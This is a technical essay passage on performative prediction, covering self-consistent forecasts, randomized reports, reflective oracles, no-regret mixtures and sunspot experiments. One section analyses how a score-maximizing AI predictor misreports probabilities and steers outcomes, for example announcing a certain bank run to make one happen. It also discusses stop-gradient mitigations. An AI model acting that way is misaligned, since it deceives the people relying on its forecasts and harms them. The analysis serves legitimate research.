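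If the only test is whether the totals match, c = 1 for every evening and S is the number of jams so far minus the number announced. K29 then announces "jam" on the first day and, after that, whatever happened the evening before. This is the copying service again, and drawing one of its past announcements at random gives "jam" with probability about 9/17 at the original bridge. So Perdomo's method produces the random definite report when the auditor checks only the totals.

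Adding the test c(p) = p brings the forecasts closer together. Against drivers who follow the rainmaker's rule, the first twelve forecasts are 100, 0, 0, 100, 0, 50, 22, 62, 27, 62, 29 and 61 per cent. After that they continue to alternate above and below 50 per cent, getting closer to it, and after 1,000 evenings they are about 48 and 52 per cent. The algorithm finds this pair of nearby probabilities without any prior information that there is a jump or where it is.

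The tests have to be continuous because the search is for a zero of S, and if S changed abruptly, it could go from positive to negative without ever being zero. The continuity of S comes from the auditor's tests and doesn't depend on how the audience reacts. The proofs of 1954 applied the same intermediate value argument, or its extension to several outcomes, to the response function, which therefore had to be continuous. Perdomo requires the auditor's tests to be continuous instead, so he can allow drivers' reactions to be arbitrarily abrupt.

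In his summary for general readers, Perdomo says that his procedures produce valid forecasts "no matter the underlying feedback loops". This is true for any list of gradual tests, but not for the two one-sided tests at one half, because the ¼ bound applies to his random predictor as it does to any other. A school that gives extra help to every pupil with a forecast below some cutoff, one of Perdomo's examples of an abrupt reaction, may want to know whether the forecasts are right on each side of exactly that cutoff.

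The conversion also works for other aims, and Farina and Perdomo have since used it to find stable mixtures of models for general losses and outcomes.

Some researchers dislike the random draw. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) argues that two identical people can receive different predictions just because the predictor tossed different coins, which fits badly with the idea that calibration makes a forecast trustworthy. A deterministic predictor can avoid this when forecasts do not affect outcomes. But when the response jumps and the forecaster has no information that distinguishes one case from another, Perdomo shows that only a random predictor can achieve even an overall match. A traffic service could use the calendar instead of a coin, announcing 49 per cent on odd dates and 51 on even ones, but an auditor who looked only at odd dates would find a jam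 every time.

### Passing the tests without explaining anything

Perdomo illustrates his warning that calibrated forecasts can explain nothing with an example in which people almost do what the forecast says. The chance of the event is p + 0.01 after a forecast p of up to one half, and p − 0.01 after a higher one. No single number is self-consistent, but the predictor can draw ½ or ½ + α with equal odds, where α is small. The error on a test c is then

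0.005 · [c(½) − c(½ + α)]

which shrinks to zero for any continuous test as α does.

The mean squared error of these forecasts is about 0.25. The outcomes are as unpredictable as tosses of a fair coin, and the forecasts explain none of their variance, which is also 0.25. If a forecaster always announced 0, the event would happen only 1 per cent of the time, and his mean squared error would be 0.01. His report would be off by one percentage point, which is no worse than either of the two random reports. He would fail only the overall match between forecasts and outcomes, by the same one point.

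Perdomo concludes that a good predictor must steer outcomes as well as match them. But squared error does not determine which way to steer them, since always announcing 1 also gives an error of 0.01. Like the regulator who forecasts a bank failure, a forecaster who chooses which figure to announce is also choosing a policy.

The guarantee for the random pair also depends on whether the auditor chooses her test before or after the forecaster fixes α. Perdomo states the guarantee for all continuous tests at once, but his proof fixes one test and then chooses α small enough for that test. If the forecaster has already fixed α, an auditor can choose a steep but continuous weight that equals 1 at ½ and −1 at ½ + α, and she will find an error of 0.01. That hardly matters in this example, where the jump is tiny, but a weight of the same kind gives an error of 0.51 against the draws of 49 and 51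 per cent at the rainmaker's bridge.

### Reflective oracles

Random answers and probabilities fit together exactly in one setting. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers computer programs that try to predict one another. If each of two programs predicts the other by running its code, neither finishes. And if some procedure could always predict a program's output, a program could consult it and do the opposite, as Caplan promises to do with his arm.

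Fallenstein and colleagues imagine an oracle, a device that programs can consult, which answers questions about the programs' probabilities. A question consists of a program M, which outputs either 0 or 1, and a threshold p. The oracle, written O(M, p), answers as follows:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the answer is 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the answer is 0.
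- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

An oracle is reflective if it obeys these rules even for programs that consult the oracle themselves.

Let M be the contrary program, which calls O(M, ½) and outputs the opposite of what the oracle returns. Let m be the probability that M outputs 1, and a the probability that the oracle returns 1. Then m = 1 − a.

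1. If m were greater than ½, the oracle would have to answer 1. M would then output 0 for certain, so m would be 0, which is a contradiction.
2. If m were less than ½, the oracle would have to answer 0. M would then output 1 for certain, so m would be 1, which is also a contradiction.
3. So m is exactly ½, and the oracle must answer 1 with probability 1 − ½ = ½.

The same reasoning works for other thresholds. If a program asks the oracle about 0.7 and does the opposite of what it answers, the program must output 1 with probability 0.7, and the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.3. The frequency of the event ends up at the point where the reaction switches, as it did at the 7,500-car bridge.

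An answer of 1 from the oracle means that the probability is at least ½, and an answer of 0 means that it is at most ½. Both answers are true when the probability is exactly ½, whereas the traffic service's figures of 49 and 51 per cent are both false.

They are statements about the chance before the draw. Once M receives an answer, its output is certain, because it outputs 0 after an answer of 1 and 1 after an answer of 0. Anyone who overheard "at least ½" and bet on 1 would lose every time. The oracle still follows its rules, because the question was about M's overall probability, not about what M would do on hearing this particular reply. A driver, however, wants to know the chance of a jam on an evening when the traffic service has said "49 per cent", and at the rainmaker's bridge that chance is 1.

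An outsider who puts the same question to the oracle gets a separate random draw, since Fallenstein and colleagues assume that different calls are independent. His answer tells him nothing about the draw that M saw, so M outputs 1 half the time whichever answer he hears.

Programs can also use the oracle to choose actions in games. A program with two possible actions sets up a coin that lands 1 with probability ½ + ½(u₁ − u₀), where u₁ and u₀ are the expected payoffs of the actions on a scale from 0 to 1. It then queries the oracle on whether that probability exceeds ½, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. The oracle can randomize only when the two actions are equally good. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that programs that choose this way play a Nash equilibrium, in which none of them could do better by changing its own strategy alone. If Holmes and Moriarty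 were two such programs, Holmes would go to Dover with probability 0.4 and Moriarty with probability 0.6, as von Neumann and Morgenstern calculated.

The proof that a reflective oracle exists uses an extension of Kakutani's fixed point theorem, which allows a response to take a whole range of values at one point. For the contrary program, the oracle's chance of answering 1 is 0 when m is below ½ and 1 when m is above it. At exactly ½ it can be anything in between, which fills the gap between 0 and 1. The traffic service cannot fill its gap in the same way, because drivers react to the number that is drawn, not to the probabilities used to draw it.

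A reflective oracle is a mathematical idealization, and no ordinary program can answer all such questions. Later work, including *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), studies "limit-computable" versions, which a program can approximate by repeatedly revising its answers. The answers eventually stop changing, although the program may never be able to detect that they have.

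## What scoring and retraining lead a predictor to report

So far the traffic service has chosen its remedy deliberately. An AI predictor's reports depend on how its developers score and train it. Methods that work well for ordinary forecasts can produce a predictor that uses neither remedy when people react to its forecasts.

### A predictor that maximizes its score

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, which means that honest reports score best when the forecast has no influence. If the chance of a jam is q whatever the service announces, a report of p has an expected squared error of

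(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term measures how far the report is from the true chance, and the second measures how uncertain the event is. Only the first depends on p, so the best report is q. When drivers react, q becomes R(p), and the report affects both terms. A predictor that accounts for its own influence can therefore lower its error by making the event easier to predict.

Such a predictor gains nothing by drawing its report at random. If drivers react to the realized draw, its expected error is only an average over the reports it might produce, like the success rate of random flat statements. At the bridge that jams whenever more than 7,500 cars arrive, drawing 39 or 41 per cent gives an expected squared error of about 0.25. Announcing 40 per cent every afternoon gives 0.16, because the bridge then never jams. The predictor would therefore always announce 40 per cent, which would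 be 40 points too high. Under the rainmaker's rule it would settle on 50 per cent and miss by 50 points.

Randomizing made sense for Foster and Vohra's forecaster because it provided a guarantee against every possible opponent. A predictor with an accurate model of its audience doesn't need that guarantee.

### Why the best-scoring report is not self-consistent

Even where a self-consistent probability exists, a score-maximizing predictor will usually publish something else. This is the main result of Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, published in 2023. At the original bridge, where R(p) = 0.9 − 0.7p, the expected squared error works out as

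0.9 − 2.5p + 2.4p²

which is lowest at p = 2.5/4.8, or about 0.521. The chance of a jam is then about 0.535.

| | Self-consistent report | Best-scoring report |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 52.9% | 52.1% |
| Chance of a jam | 52.9% | 53.5% |
| Error from the mismatch | 0 | 0.0002 |
| Error from uncertainty | 0.2491 | 0.2487 |
| Expected squared error | 0.2491 | 0.2490 |

By announcing a figure that is slightly too low, the predictor attracts a few more drivers and makes a jam slightly more likely. An event with a 53.5 per cent chance is a little easier to predict than one with a 52.9 per cent chance, and this gain outweighs the small mismatch between the announced figure and the actual chance.

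The gain is so small that a system learning purely by trial and error would need more than 40,000 evenings with each announcement before the difference in average error exceeded one standard error. A predictor that could work out the response function would find the better score at once.

For squared error, the best report strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

R(p) − p = s(p − ½)

where s is the rate at which the chance of the event falls as the report rises. The two sides are both zero only if the report is one half or the response is flat at that point. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for all smooth, strictly proper scoring rules. If nature picks the response function at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the probability that the best-scoring report is also self-consistent is zero, leaving aside reports of exactly 0 or 1.

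The size of the misreport depends on how the audience responds to the forecast. If the predictor is scored by squared error and the chance of the event falls linearly as the published probability rises, the best-scoring forecast is never more than about 7 percentage points from the resulting chance. The gap can be much larger when forecasts help to fulfil themselves. Suppose the chance of an event is 0.26 + 0.5p, where p is the published probability, so that 52 per cent is self-consistent. Announcing 52 per cent gives an expected squared error of 0.2496. Announcing 100 per cent raises the chance to 76 per cent and lowers the expected error to 0.24, so the predictor scores best by overstating the chance by 24 points.

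In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated responses, Oesterheld and colleagues found an average distance of 0.10 between the reported and true distributions. Overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7 would produce the same distance. The responses were all linear, so the figure is only a rough guide to how a real audience would affect the reports.

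### Choosing which outcome to bring about

If several probabilities are self-consistent, the score also affects which outcome the predictor promotes. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI forecasts a bank run, while readers decide from the forecast whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run is

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

which makes 10, 60 and 90 per cent self-consistent. The expected squared errors are as follows.

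| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Announcing that a run is certain scores best, because the announcement makes a run almost certain. A predictor that maximized this score would cause a run that announcing a 10 per cent chance would probably have prevented.

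Changing the scoring rule can make reports more accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for a yes-or-no event, if the slope of the response has a known limit, some proper scoring rule brings the best report as close as desired to the true chance. One such rule gives a score of e^(Kp)(1/K + 1 − p) if the event happens and e^(Kp)(1/K − p) if it does not. The misreport is at most the slope divided by K, so K = 70 keeps it within one percentage point for any slope up to 0.7.

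The drawback is that the penalty for a small misreport varies enormously with the true chance. With K = 70, it is about 117,000 times as large when the true chance is two thirds as when it is one half. An AI system trained on this rule might learn to forecast well near two thirds and badly near one half. The paper proves that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect. It also proves that with three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small if only a limit on the slope of the response is known.

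The exponential rule also favours one of the self-consistent reports, the highest, so the newspaper's AI would announce a figure near 90 per cent. A mirror-image rule favours the lowest, which would help a designer who already knew that the lower figure was the safe one.

### Predictors that do not optimize their influence

A predictor can avoid these incentives if it takes the chance of the event as given when choosing its report. Treutlein and Hudson describe this with the "stop-gradient", an operation in machine-learning software. Training usually follows the gradient, the direction in which small changes improve the score most. Here, the stop-gradient makes the software treat the chance of the event as a constant when it calculates that direction, even though the chance depends on the report.

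They picture the result as a game between two parts of the predictor. One part chooses the report p to maximize its expected score, taking the believed chance q as fixed. The other chooses q to match R(p), taking the report as fixed. In a Nash equilibrium, the first part must choose p = q, because the scoring rule is strictly proper, and the second must choose q = R(p). Together these give p = R(p), so the equilibria are exactly the self-consistent forecasts.

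A predictor might acquire this structure by training on historical data, which its reports cannot change. It would learn to model the world and report what its model predicts, but steering the outcome would never have improved its score. Ordinary training on live data can have the same effect. If the service publishes p, observes the outcome y, and adjusts p to reduce (y − p)² while treating y as fixed, the average adjustment is proportional to R(p) − p, as in the service's rule of partial correction. At a forecast of 52.1 per cent, jams occur on 53.5 per cent of evenings, so training raises the forecast until it reaches 52.9 per cent.

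Reinforcement learning tries various reports and favours those that have scored well. Each score includes the effect of the report on the outcome, so this method leads towards 52.1 per cent. Treutlein and Hudson also warn that developers who compare several training procedures and keep the one with the lowest total error may select a procedure that steers outcomes, even if each procedure contains a stop-gradient.

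If there are several self-consistent forecasts, the one that training reaches depends on the starting point. With small steps, the newspaper's AI ends at 10 per cent if it starts below 60 per cent and at 90 per cent if it starts above. The predictor may still cause a bank run, but it does not select that outcome to improve its score. Treutlein and Hudson consider this safer than deliberate selection, though they would prefer oracles that forecast only what they cannot influence.

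Competition can weaken the incentive too. In their model of a prediction market, many traders submit probabilities, the market publishes the weighted average, and each trader is scored on his own probability. A trader with a small weight has little influence on the event, so he does best by reporting its probability almost exactly. If 100 equally weighted traders, scored by squared error, set the forecast for the bridge, the equilibrium forecast differs from the self-consistent one by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

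None of this produces a random forecast when no single number is self-consistent. Under the rainmaker's rule, for example, the two-part game has no equilibrium, even if each part can randomize. The best reply to a random q is its average, which is a single number, and the best reply to a single report is also a single number.

### Retraining on the latest data or on all of it

A real system in this position would keep changing its forecast, and the result depends on which data its owner uses to retrain it. In Farina and Perdomo's contrarian example, which comes from a 2020 paper by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, the outcome is 1 unless the prediction exceeds one half, and the loss is the squared error. If the owner refits the model only to the latest outcome, its predictions alternate between 0 and 1, like those of the copying service.

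An owner who fits the model to all past data publishes the average of the outcomes so far. Starting from 0, the predictions are 0, 100, 50, 66.7, 50, 60, 50 and 57.1 per cent. From the third prediction on, every second one is exactly 50 per cent, and the others fall towards it, reaching 50.05 per cent by round 1,000. The process ends up with two nearby probabilities, one on either side of the jump, much as K29 did.

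Half of the outcomes are 1 in both histories, so the best fixed prediction for each, 50 per cent, would have had a mean squared error of 0.25. The alternating predictions have an error of 1, while the predictions fitted to all past data have an average error of about 0.253 over 1,000 rounds.

### Why a mixture of past models is stable

Farina and Perdomo show that this works far beyond the example. Write θ for a model, D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using it, and ℓ(z; θ) for its loss on a data point z. Their standard of performative stability, which the coin toss between "jam" and "clear" failed, then allows a small margin ε. A mixture μ of models is ε-performatively stable if

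E[ℓ(z; θ)] ≤ E[ℓ(z; θ′)] + ε for every single model θ′

where θ is a random draw from μ, and z then comes from D(θ). Like the private diary, θ′ has no audience.

The theorem applies to any "no-regret" learner, meaning one whose average regret per round goes to zero whatever data arrive. Regret after T rounds is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight. If one keeps all T models and draws one of them with equal odds for each use, the mixture is ε-stable with ε = Regret/T, on average over the training data. The theorem requires a bounded loss and a learner that chooses its models without randomizing, but it puts no condition on how the data depend on the current model, so people may react abruptly and may change their own characteristics as well as the outcome.

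The proof resembles that of Perdomo's theorem, with a fixed rival model θ′ in place of the auditor's test. The learner fixes its model before each round's data arrive, so the difference between actual and expected losses averages zero, whatever happened in earlier rounds (these differences form a martingale difference sequence). The rival's expected advantage over the mixture therefore equals its expected advantage on the data that actually arrived, which the learner's guarantee limits to Regret/T.

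The learner's guarantee must hold even if the opponent sees each model before choosing the data, as in the leaky game, where ordinary calibration fails. It can hold because regret compares the learner with one fixed model and does not require every report to match events.

How fast ε shrinks depends on the loss. For convex losses, whose graphs never curve downwards, gradient descent reduces ε in proportion to 1/√T. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount, fitting to all past data reduces it in proportion to (log T)/T. For a single published probability under squared error, the bound is (1 + log T)/T, or about 0.008 after 1,000 rounds. The actual figure in the example above was 0.003. Prediction from many characteristics under squared or logarithmic loss can also reach a rate of about (log T)/T, but it needs a more elaborate method, and the rate is multiplied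 by a factor that depends on the number of parameters.

The theorem also covers several predictors that influence the same events, such as competing navigation apps. If each is a no-regret learner, the record of their joint choices forms a stable mixture, in which no predictor could have done better on the data it received by switching to a single model. If people react to the whole history of models, only a weaker result holds, that the sequence of models used during training has low regret. An old model drawn again later may not get the same reaction as it did the first time.

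### What stability does not promise

A developer must make the random draw as a separate step. A developer who trained on all past data under the rainmaker's rule and then deployed only the last model would publish a figure at or just above 50 per cent every day, and the outcome would be the same every day.

Nor does stability make the individual forecasts accurate. When the only alternatives are fixed probabilities and the loss is squared error, a mixture is exactly stable if and only if

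E[(p − R(p))²] ≤ Var(R(p))

The left side is the average squared difference between the reports and the true chances. The right side is the variance of those chances from one draw to another. The mixture's reports can therefore be less accurate when its random draws change the chances more. Under the rainmaker's rule, the chance switches between 0 and 1, so the variance can be as high as 0.25, which allows every report to be off by 50 percentage points.

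The condition is much more demanding at the original bridge. The mismatch there is 1.7 times the distance between the report and the self-consistent number, while the chance varies only 0.7 times as much as the report. The inequality can hold only if the service announces 9/17 every time, so the only exactly stable mixture is to publish the self-consistent probability.

The average forecast of a stable mixture need not even match how often the event happens. Suppose a forecast of 10 per cent always prevents an event and a forecast of 100 per cent always brings it about. A service that chooses between them at random with equal probability announces 55 per cent on average, but the event happens half the time. The mixture is stable because its mean squared error is only 0.005, compared with 0.25 for the best fixed forecast on the same data.

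Treutlein and Hudson use a stricter notion of regret that compares the predictor with an expert who knows the chance of the event in each round. If the response is continuous and the score is strictly proper, a predictor's average regret goes to zero if and only if its average forecasting error does. No predictor could achieve that under the rainmaker's rule. Farina and Perdomo's learners succeed there because their regret compares them only with models that make the same prediction every time.

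### How many models one has to deploy

A no-regret learner may need to deploy thousands of models, which is often impractical. A large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but be able to release a new model only a few dozen times a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) therefore looks for the smallest number of deployments that produces a stable mixture.

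Their method repeatedly shrinks a region of candidate models. In each round, it deploys a model from the region, collects a batch of responses, and calculates which direction of change would reduce the model's loss on those responses. It then discards the part of the region that lies in the opposite direction. Once the region is small enough, it calculates the odds for the mixture from the recorded responses, without deploying any more models.

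With a single probability, this amounts to repeatedly halving the range. In the 2020 example, the owner first deploys 50 per cent. The outcome is 1, so he discards everything below 50. He then deploys 75 per cent, the outcome is 0, and he discards everything above 75. After ten deployments he has reached 50.1 per cent, and an equal mixture of 50 and 50.1 per cent is stable to within 0.0005. Fitting to all past data would take more than 7,000 rounds to do as well.

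For a model with d parameters and a convex loss, the method needs roughly d·log(1/ε) deployments. Farina and Perdomo prove that when ε is small compared with 1/d, no method can do substantially better in the worst case, because one can disguise a hard minimization problem as a performative one in which each deployment reveals only the value and slope of the hidden function at one point. The number of data points still grows much faster than the number of deployments, roughly in proportion to d/ε², or to d/ε for strongly convex losses.

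Exact stability may be impossible. In the 2020 example, the ε of a mixture of two predictions shrinks as they approach each other from opposite sides of the jump, but it never reaches zero. Without a convex loss, even approximate stability can fail. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome equals the model's prediction, and the loss is lowest for predictions far from the outcome. For every mixture, some single model has a loss at least 0.25 lower.

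### When one model can replace the mixture

The mean of a mixture is not always a good substitute for the mixture. The mean of 49 and 51 per cent is 50 per cent, which fails completely under the rainmaker's rule. Farina and Perdomo show that the mean is itself a stable model if the loss is strongly convex, a number ρ is at most 1, and the mixture satisfies a slightly stronger form of stability, which their method can also deliver. The number ρ measures how strongly the data respond to the model relative to how sharply the loss curves. For a single published probability under squared error, ρ is the steepest slope of the response, which is 0.7 at the original bridge.

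Above that threshold, a single stable model may exist but be very hard to find. Farina and Perdomo report that Anagnostides and colleagues proved in 2026 that finding one is PPAD-hard once ρ exceeds 1 by a fixed margin. That makes it at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. The proof applies even when the loss is well behaved and the data change gradually with the model.

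| How the data respond | A single stable model | A stable mixture: ε after T rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradually and weakly (ρ below 1) | Exists and is easy to find | About (log T)/T |
| Gradually but strongly (ρ well above 1) | Exists but can be hard to find | About (log T)/T |
| With jumps, squared or logarithmic loss | May not exist | About (log T)/T |
| With jumps, any convex loss | May not exist | About 1/√T |

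The hardness result matters for models with many parameters. A service that publishes one probability to everyone can find a self-consistent value by repeatedly halving the search interval, provided the response is continuous, however steep, and the service collects enough data at each step. A school system that predicts graduation from dozens of pupil characteristics may have no comparable method, and a random choice among several models may be the only stable arrangement it can compute.

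## Whether people heed a forecast they know was drawn at random

The probability of about 0.53 for a "jam" announcement was calculated from the chances of a jam after each statement, 0.2 and 0.9. The calculation assumed that drivers would react the same way if they knew the statement was chosen at random. In theory they should not. In experiments, people do sometimes follow announcements they know to be random, though mostly in situations where forecasts tend to fulfil themselves.

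### Why a driver should ignore the draw

Suppose a driver puts the chance of bad road conditions tonight at 60 per cent. She then hears "jam" on the radio, and she knows that the service announces "jam" with probability q whatever the conditions. By Bayes' rule, her estimate after the announcement is

0.6q / (0.6q + 0.4q) = 0.6

The q cancels, so she learns nothing about the road from the announcement. Her probability would also have stayed at 60 per cent after a "clear" announcement. She has no reason to treat the two announcements differently, and if other drivers reason as she does, the same number of cars set out after either one.

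She may still react to the odds. A service that sets its odds each afternoon from what it knows about the evening's traffic reveals some of that knowledge when it publishes them. Drivers who hear that tonight's odds of a "jam" announcement are 53 per cent can treat this number as a forecast. The chance of a jam is then R(q), their response to the published number, and the announced and actual totals agree when

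q = R(q)

This is the condition for a self-consistent published probability. Once the audience understands how the random report is drawn, the report amounts to a published probability, and the service could skip the draw without losing anything.

If the service uses the same odds every evening, drivers learn nothing even from the odds. The chance of a jam then stays what it would have been without an announcement. If that chance is 60 per cent, the number of jams announced matches the number that occur only if the service announces "jam" on 60 per cent of evenings.

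The announcements come true more often when drivers ignore them. A jam then has a 9/17 chance of occurring after either announcement, and is announced with the same probability, so the announcements are right with probability (9/17)² + (8/17)², or about 50 per cent, compared with 15 per cent when drivers reacted to them. Drivers who ignore an announcement are in the same position as drivers who have not heard it, so publishing it makes no difference.

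The argument assumes that drivers know the odds. Suppose instead that half of all evenings are busy and half are quiet, and that only the service can tell which is which. It announces "jam" with probability 0.63 on busy evenings and 0.44 on quiet ones, and does not reveal that night's odds. A driver who hears "jam" can then infer that the evening is busy with probability 0.63/(0.63 + 0.44), or about 59 per cent. This gives her some reason to listen, but she would learn more from hearing the odds themselves.

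### What drivers would learn from the record

Drivers who had never heard of the chance device would still discover that the announcements mislead them. Suppose a driver is 99 per cent sure that the service is right nine times in ten, and allows a 1 per cent chance that it is wrong nine times in ten. A jam after a "clear" announcement is nine times as likely if the service is usually wrong as if it is usually right. After three such jams, her odds have moved from 99 to 1 in the service's favour to 729 to 99 against it. She is now 88 per cent sure that the service is usually wrong and that "clear" means a jam is likely. At the original bridge this could easily happen within a fortnight.

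She would learn more slowly that "jam" announcements can be wrong, because drivers who took the train after hearing one would not see the empty bridge. Those who drove after a wrong "clear" would sit in the queue, so the "clear" announcements would probably lose credibility first.

As drivers learn, the response values of 0.2 and 0.9 stop being accurate, and so do the odds the service calculated from them. Suppose the chance of a jam became 0.9 after "jam" and 0.2 after "clear". The old odds would then produce jams on 57 per cent of evenings instead of 53. Most announcements would come true, so drivers would begin to trust them again, and their reactions would move back toward the original values.

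Reactions can settle only when drivers' beliefs about each announcement match what follows it. Let F(x) be the chance of a jam when drivers believe that the chance is x. If they have learned that a jam follows "jam" with probability a and "clear" with probability b, and their reactions keep those figures in place, then

a = F(a) and b = F(b)

When drivers want to avoid a crowded bridge, more of them stay away the more likely they think a jam is, so F falls as x rises. A decreasing function's graph crosses the diagonal at most once, so a and b must be equal. With F(x) = 0.9 − 0.7x, both are 9/17. Once drivers have learned how often a jam follows each announcement, "jam" and "clear" mean the same to them, and the chance of a jam after either is the self-consistent probability that the service could have published instead. If F jumps past the diagonal, as under the rainmaker's rule, no such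 a or b exists and drivers' beliefs never settle.

### Heeding a draw because others do

The last step of that proof fails when people want to do what others do, because F then rises with x and may cross the diagonal several times. In the example of the newspaper whose readers decide whether to withdraw their money, 10, 60 and 90 per cent were all self-consistent chances of a bank run. Suppose the newspaper tosses a coin each day to decide whether to print "run" or "no run". If depositors have learned that a run follows the first headline 90 per cent of the time and the second 10 per cent of the time, their reactions will keep those figures true. The coin contains no information about the bank, but each depositor has good reason to heed the headline because the others do. The newspaper announces a run on half of the days, which is also how often runs occur, and 90 per cent of its headlines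 come true.

Economists call a public random signal of this kind a sunspot. The name goes back to William Stanley Jevons's nineteenth-century belief that solar activity drove the business cycle. *Do Sunspots Matter?* (Arifovic and Jiang, 2014) credits Azariadis (1981) and Cass and Shell (1983) with showing that an economy with several self-fulfilling equilibria also has equilibria in which a sunspot determines which one occurs.

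If depositors suspect that others will believe a random forecast of a bank run, they have a reason to heed it themselves, because they should withdraw their money before the bank runs out. The same suspicion gives drivers a reason to ignore a random forecast of a traffic jam, because they should expect others to stay away and leave the bridge empty.

If this is right, people heed random forecasts mainly where forecasters do not need them. A newspaper that printed "no run" every day would also be right nine times in ten, and there would be far fewer bank runs. The traffic service considered a random draw only because both of its definite forecasts defeated themselves, but its audience can be expected to learn to ignore the draw.

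### The first sunspots in the laboratory

Experimenters have tested random signals mostly in settings where people gain by matching one another. *The Power of Sunspots* (Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer, 2012) describes the first attempt, made by Marimon, Spear and Sunder in 1993. A square on the subjects' screens blinked red in odd periods and yellow in even ones. For the first 16 to 20 periods, real changes in the size of the market moved prices up and down in step with the colours. After the experimenters removed these changes, subjects in four of the five sessions kept forecasting alternating prices, but they may have done so from habit without looking at the square.

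*Sunspots in the Laboratory* (Duffy and Fisher, 2005) reported the first direct evidence that such signals can move a market. The market had two possible equilibrium prices, and the signal was an announcement that "the forecast is high" or "the forecast is low". In a training phase, subjects saw high and low prices together with the matching announcements. Afterwards, the announcements always affected behaviour in call markets, where traders submit bids and offers without seeing those of others. In double auctions, they did so in only four of nine cases. Traders in these auctions can watch bids and offers arrive, so they have less need of an announcement to guess what others are doing.

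The wording also mattered. In sessions without this training, which announced "the forecast is sunshine" or "the forecast is rain", the signal had no effect. Depositors or traders can coordinate on a coin toss only if they agree on what heads and tails mean, and "high" suggests a price more readily than "sunshine" does.

The training makes it hard to apply the result to forecasts that people know are random. Subjects who have seen an announcement match prices in every practice round have reason to heed it, whatever they believe about its origin. Later experiments are a better test because subjects were told explicitly in the instructions that the announcements would be chosen at random.

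### Random forecasts of bank withdrawals

Arifovic and Jiang had groups of ten people act as bank depositors. Each person started every round with one experimental dollar in the bank and chose whether to withdraw it or wait. In the version that mattered most, the bank promised 1.54 dollars to everyone who withdrew, then doubled whatever was left and divided it among those who had waited. Those who waited got 1.73 dollars each if two people withdrew and nothing if eight did.

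Before each decision, everyone saw the same forecast, which in this version was either "3 or more" or "3 or less" withdrawals. The instructions said that the forecasts were randomly generated and could be right or wrong, and that the experimenter knew no better than the subjects how many people would withdraw. Each forecast had an 80 per cent chance of being the same as the one before. Subjects played 50 paid rounds after six practice rounds, in which the experimenters set the number of withdrawals so that every forecast came true.

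Arifovic and Jiang ran six sessions with each of three payoff schemes, using 180 subjects in all. Waiting paid more than withdrawing only if enough depositors waited, and the number required differed between schemes.

| Share of depositors who must wait for waiting to pay | Average withdrawals after a forecast of few | Average withdrawals after a forecast of many | Sessions that followed the forecast throughout |
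|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0 of 6 |
| 70% | 3.30 | 8.39 | 4 of 6 |
| 90% | 8.09 | 8.78 | 0 of 6 |

When the bank needed only a fifth of its depositors to wait in order to survive, almost everyone waited, even after a forecast of many withdrawals. When it needed nine tenths to wait, most people withdrew whatever the forecast. In the middle case, where a reasonable person could be unsure what the others would do, the forecast decided whether the bank survived, even though everybody knew the forecast had been drawn at random.

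In the other two sessions with the middle scheme, subjects responded to the random forecast at first. Twice early on, however, it predicted few withdrawals and too many people withdrew for it to come true. After about 20 rounds in one session and 26 in the other, subjects stopped responding to the forecast and kept withdrawing their money. This fits the learning argument, in which a depositor follows the forecast because she expects others to, and a few failures are enough to make her doubt it. At the bridge, every announcement is likely to fail, so drivers would see such failures almost every evening.

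The practice rounds may have made subjects more likely to heed the forecasts, since they had already seen six forecasts come true. But all three payoff schemes included practice rounds, and they made little difference in two of the schemes.

### Signals that only some people see

Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2017) showed in a revised version of *The Power of Sunspots* that people can follow a random signal without any training. Their 288 subjects played in fixed groups of six and were randomly paired within their group in each of 80 rounds. Without communicating, each member of a pair chose a whole number from 0 to 100. Each earned 200 points minus a fiftieth of the squared difference between their numbers, so a difference of 100 left them with nothing. A pair could earn the full 200 points each by matching on any number, but 50 was the safest choice because a partner's number could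 be at most 50 away from it.

Without a signal, every group settled on 50, usually within a few rounds. In another version, both members of a pair saw the same random signal, either 0 or 100. The instructions explained how the computer generated it, and subjects answered questions to check they understood that it did not affect their payoffs. Even so, every group came to choose the number it showed. In the last ten rounds, the average choice was 49.8 away from 50, out of a possible 50. People left the safe number for one of the two riskiest because they could rely on their partners to do the same.

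Signals that each person saw separately had a much weaker effect. The computer drew 0 or 100, then gave each subject a private signal that matched this number with a fixed probability. When that probability was 75 per cent, two partners received the same signal 62.5 per cent of the time, and all groups settled on 50. When it was 95 per cent, partners received the same signal 90.5 per cent of the time, and two groups' choices came to depend on their signals, though this was not an equilibrium.

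Fehr and colleagues prove that players in equilibrium ignore private signals of this kind. A player's best choice is the number he expects his partner to choose on average. If your partner always chooses the number on his signal, your own signal is 0, and the two signals agree 90.5 per cent of the time, his choice averages 9.5, so your best choice is 9.5. If he reasons the same way, his choice also moves towards 50, and your best choice moves further. Each step of this reasoning shrinks the distance from 50 to 81 per cent of its previous value, from 50 to 40.5, then to 32.8, and eventually to zero. When the signals agree only 62.5 per cent of the time, each step leaves a quarter of the distance, and two steps bring the choice to about 47.

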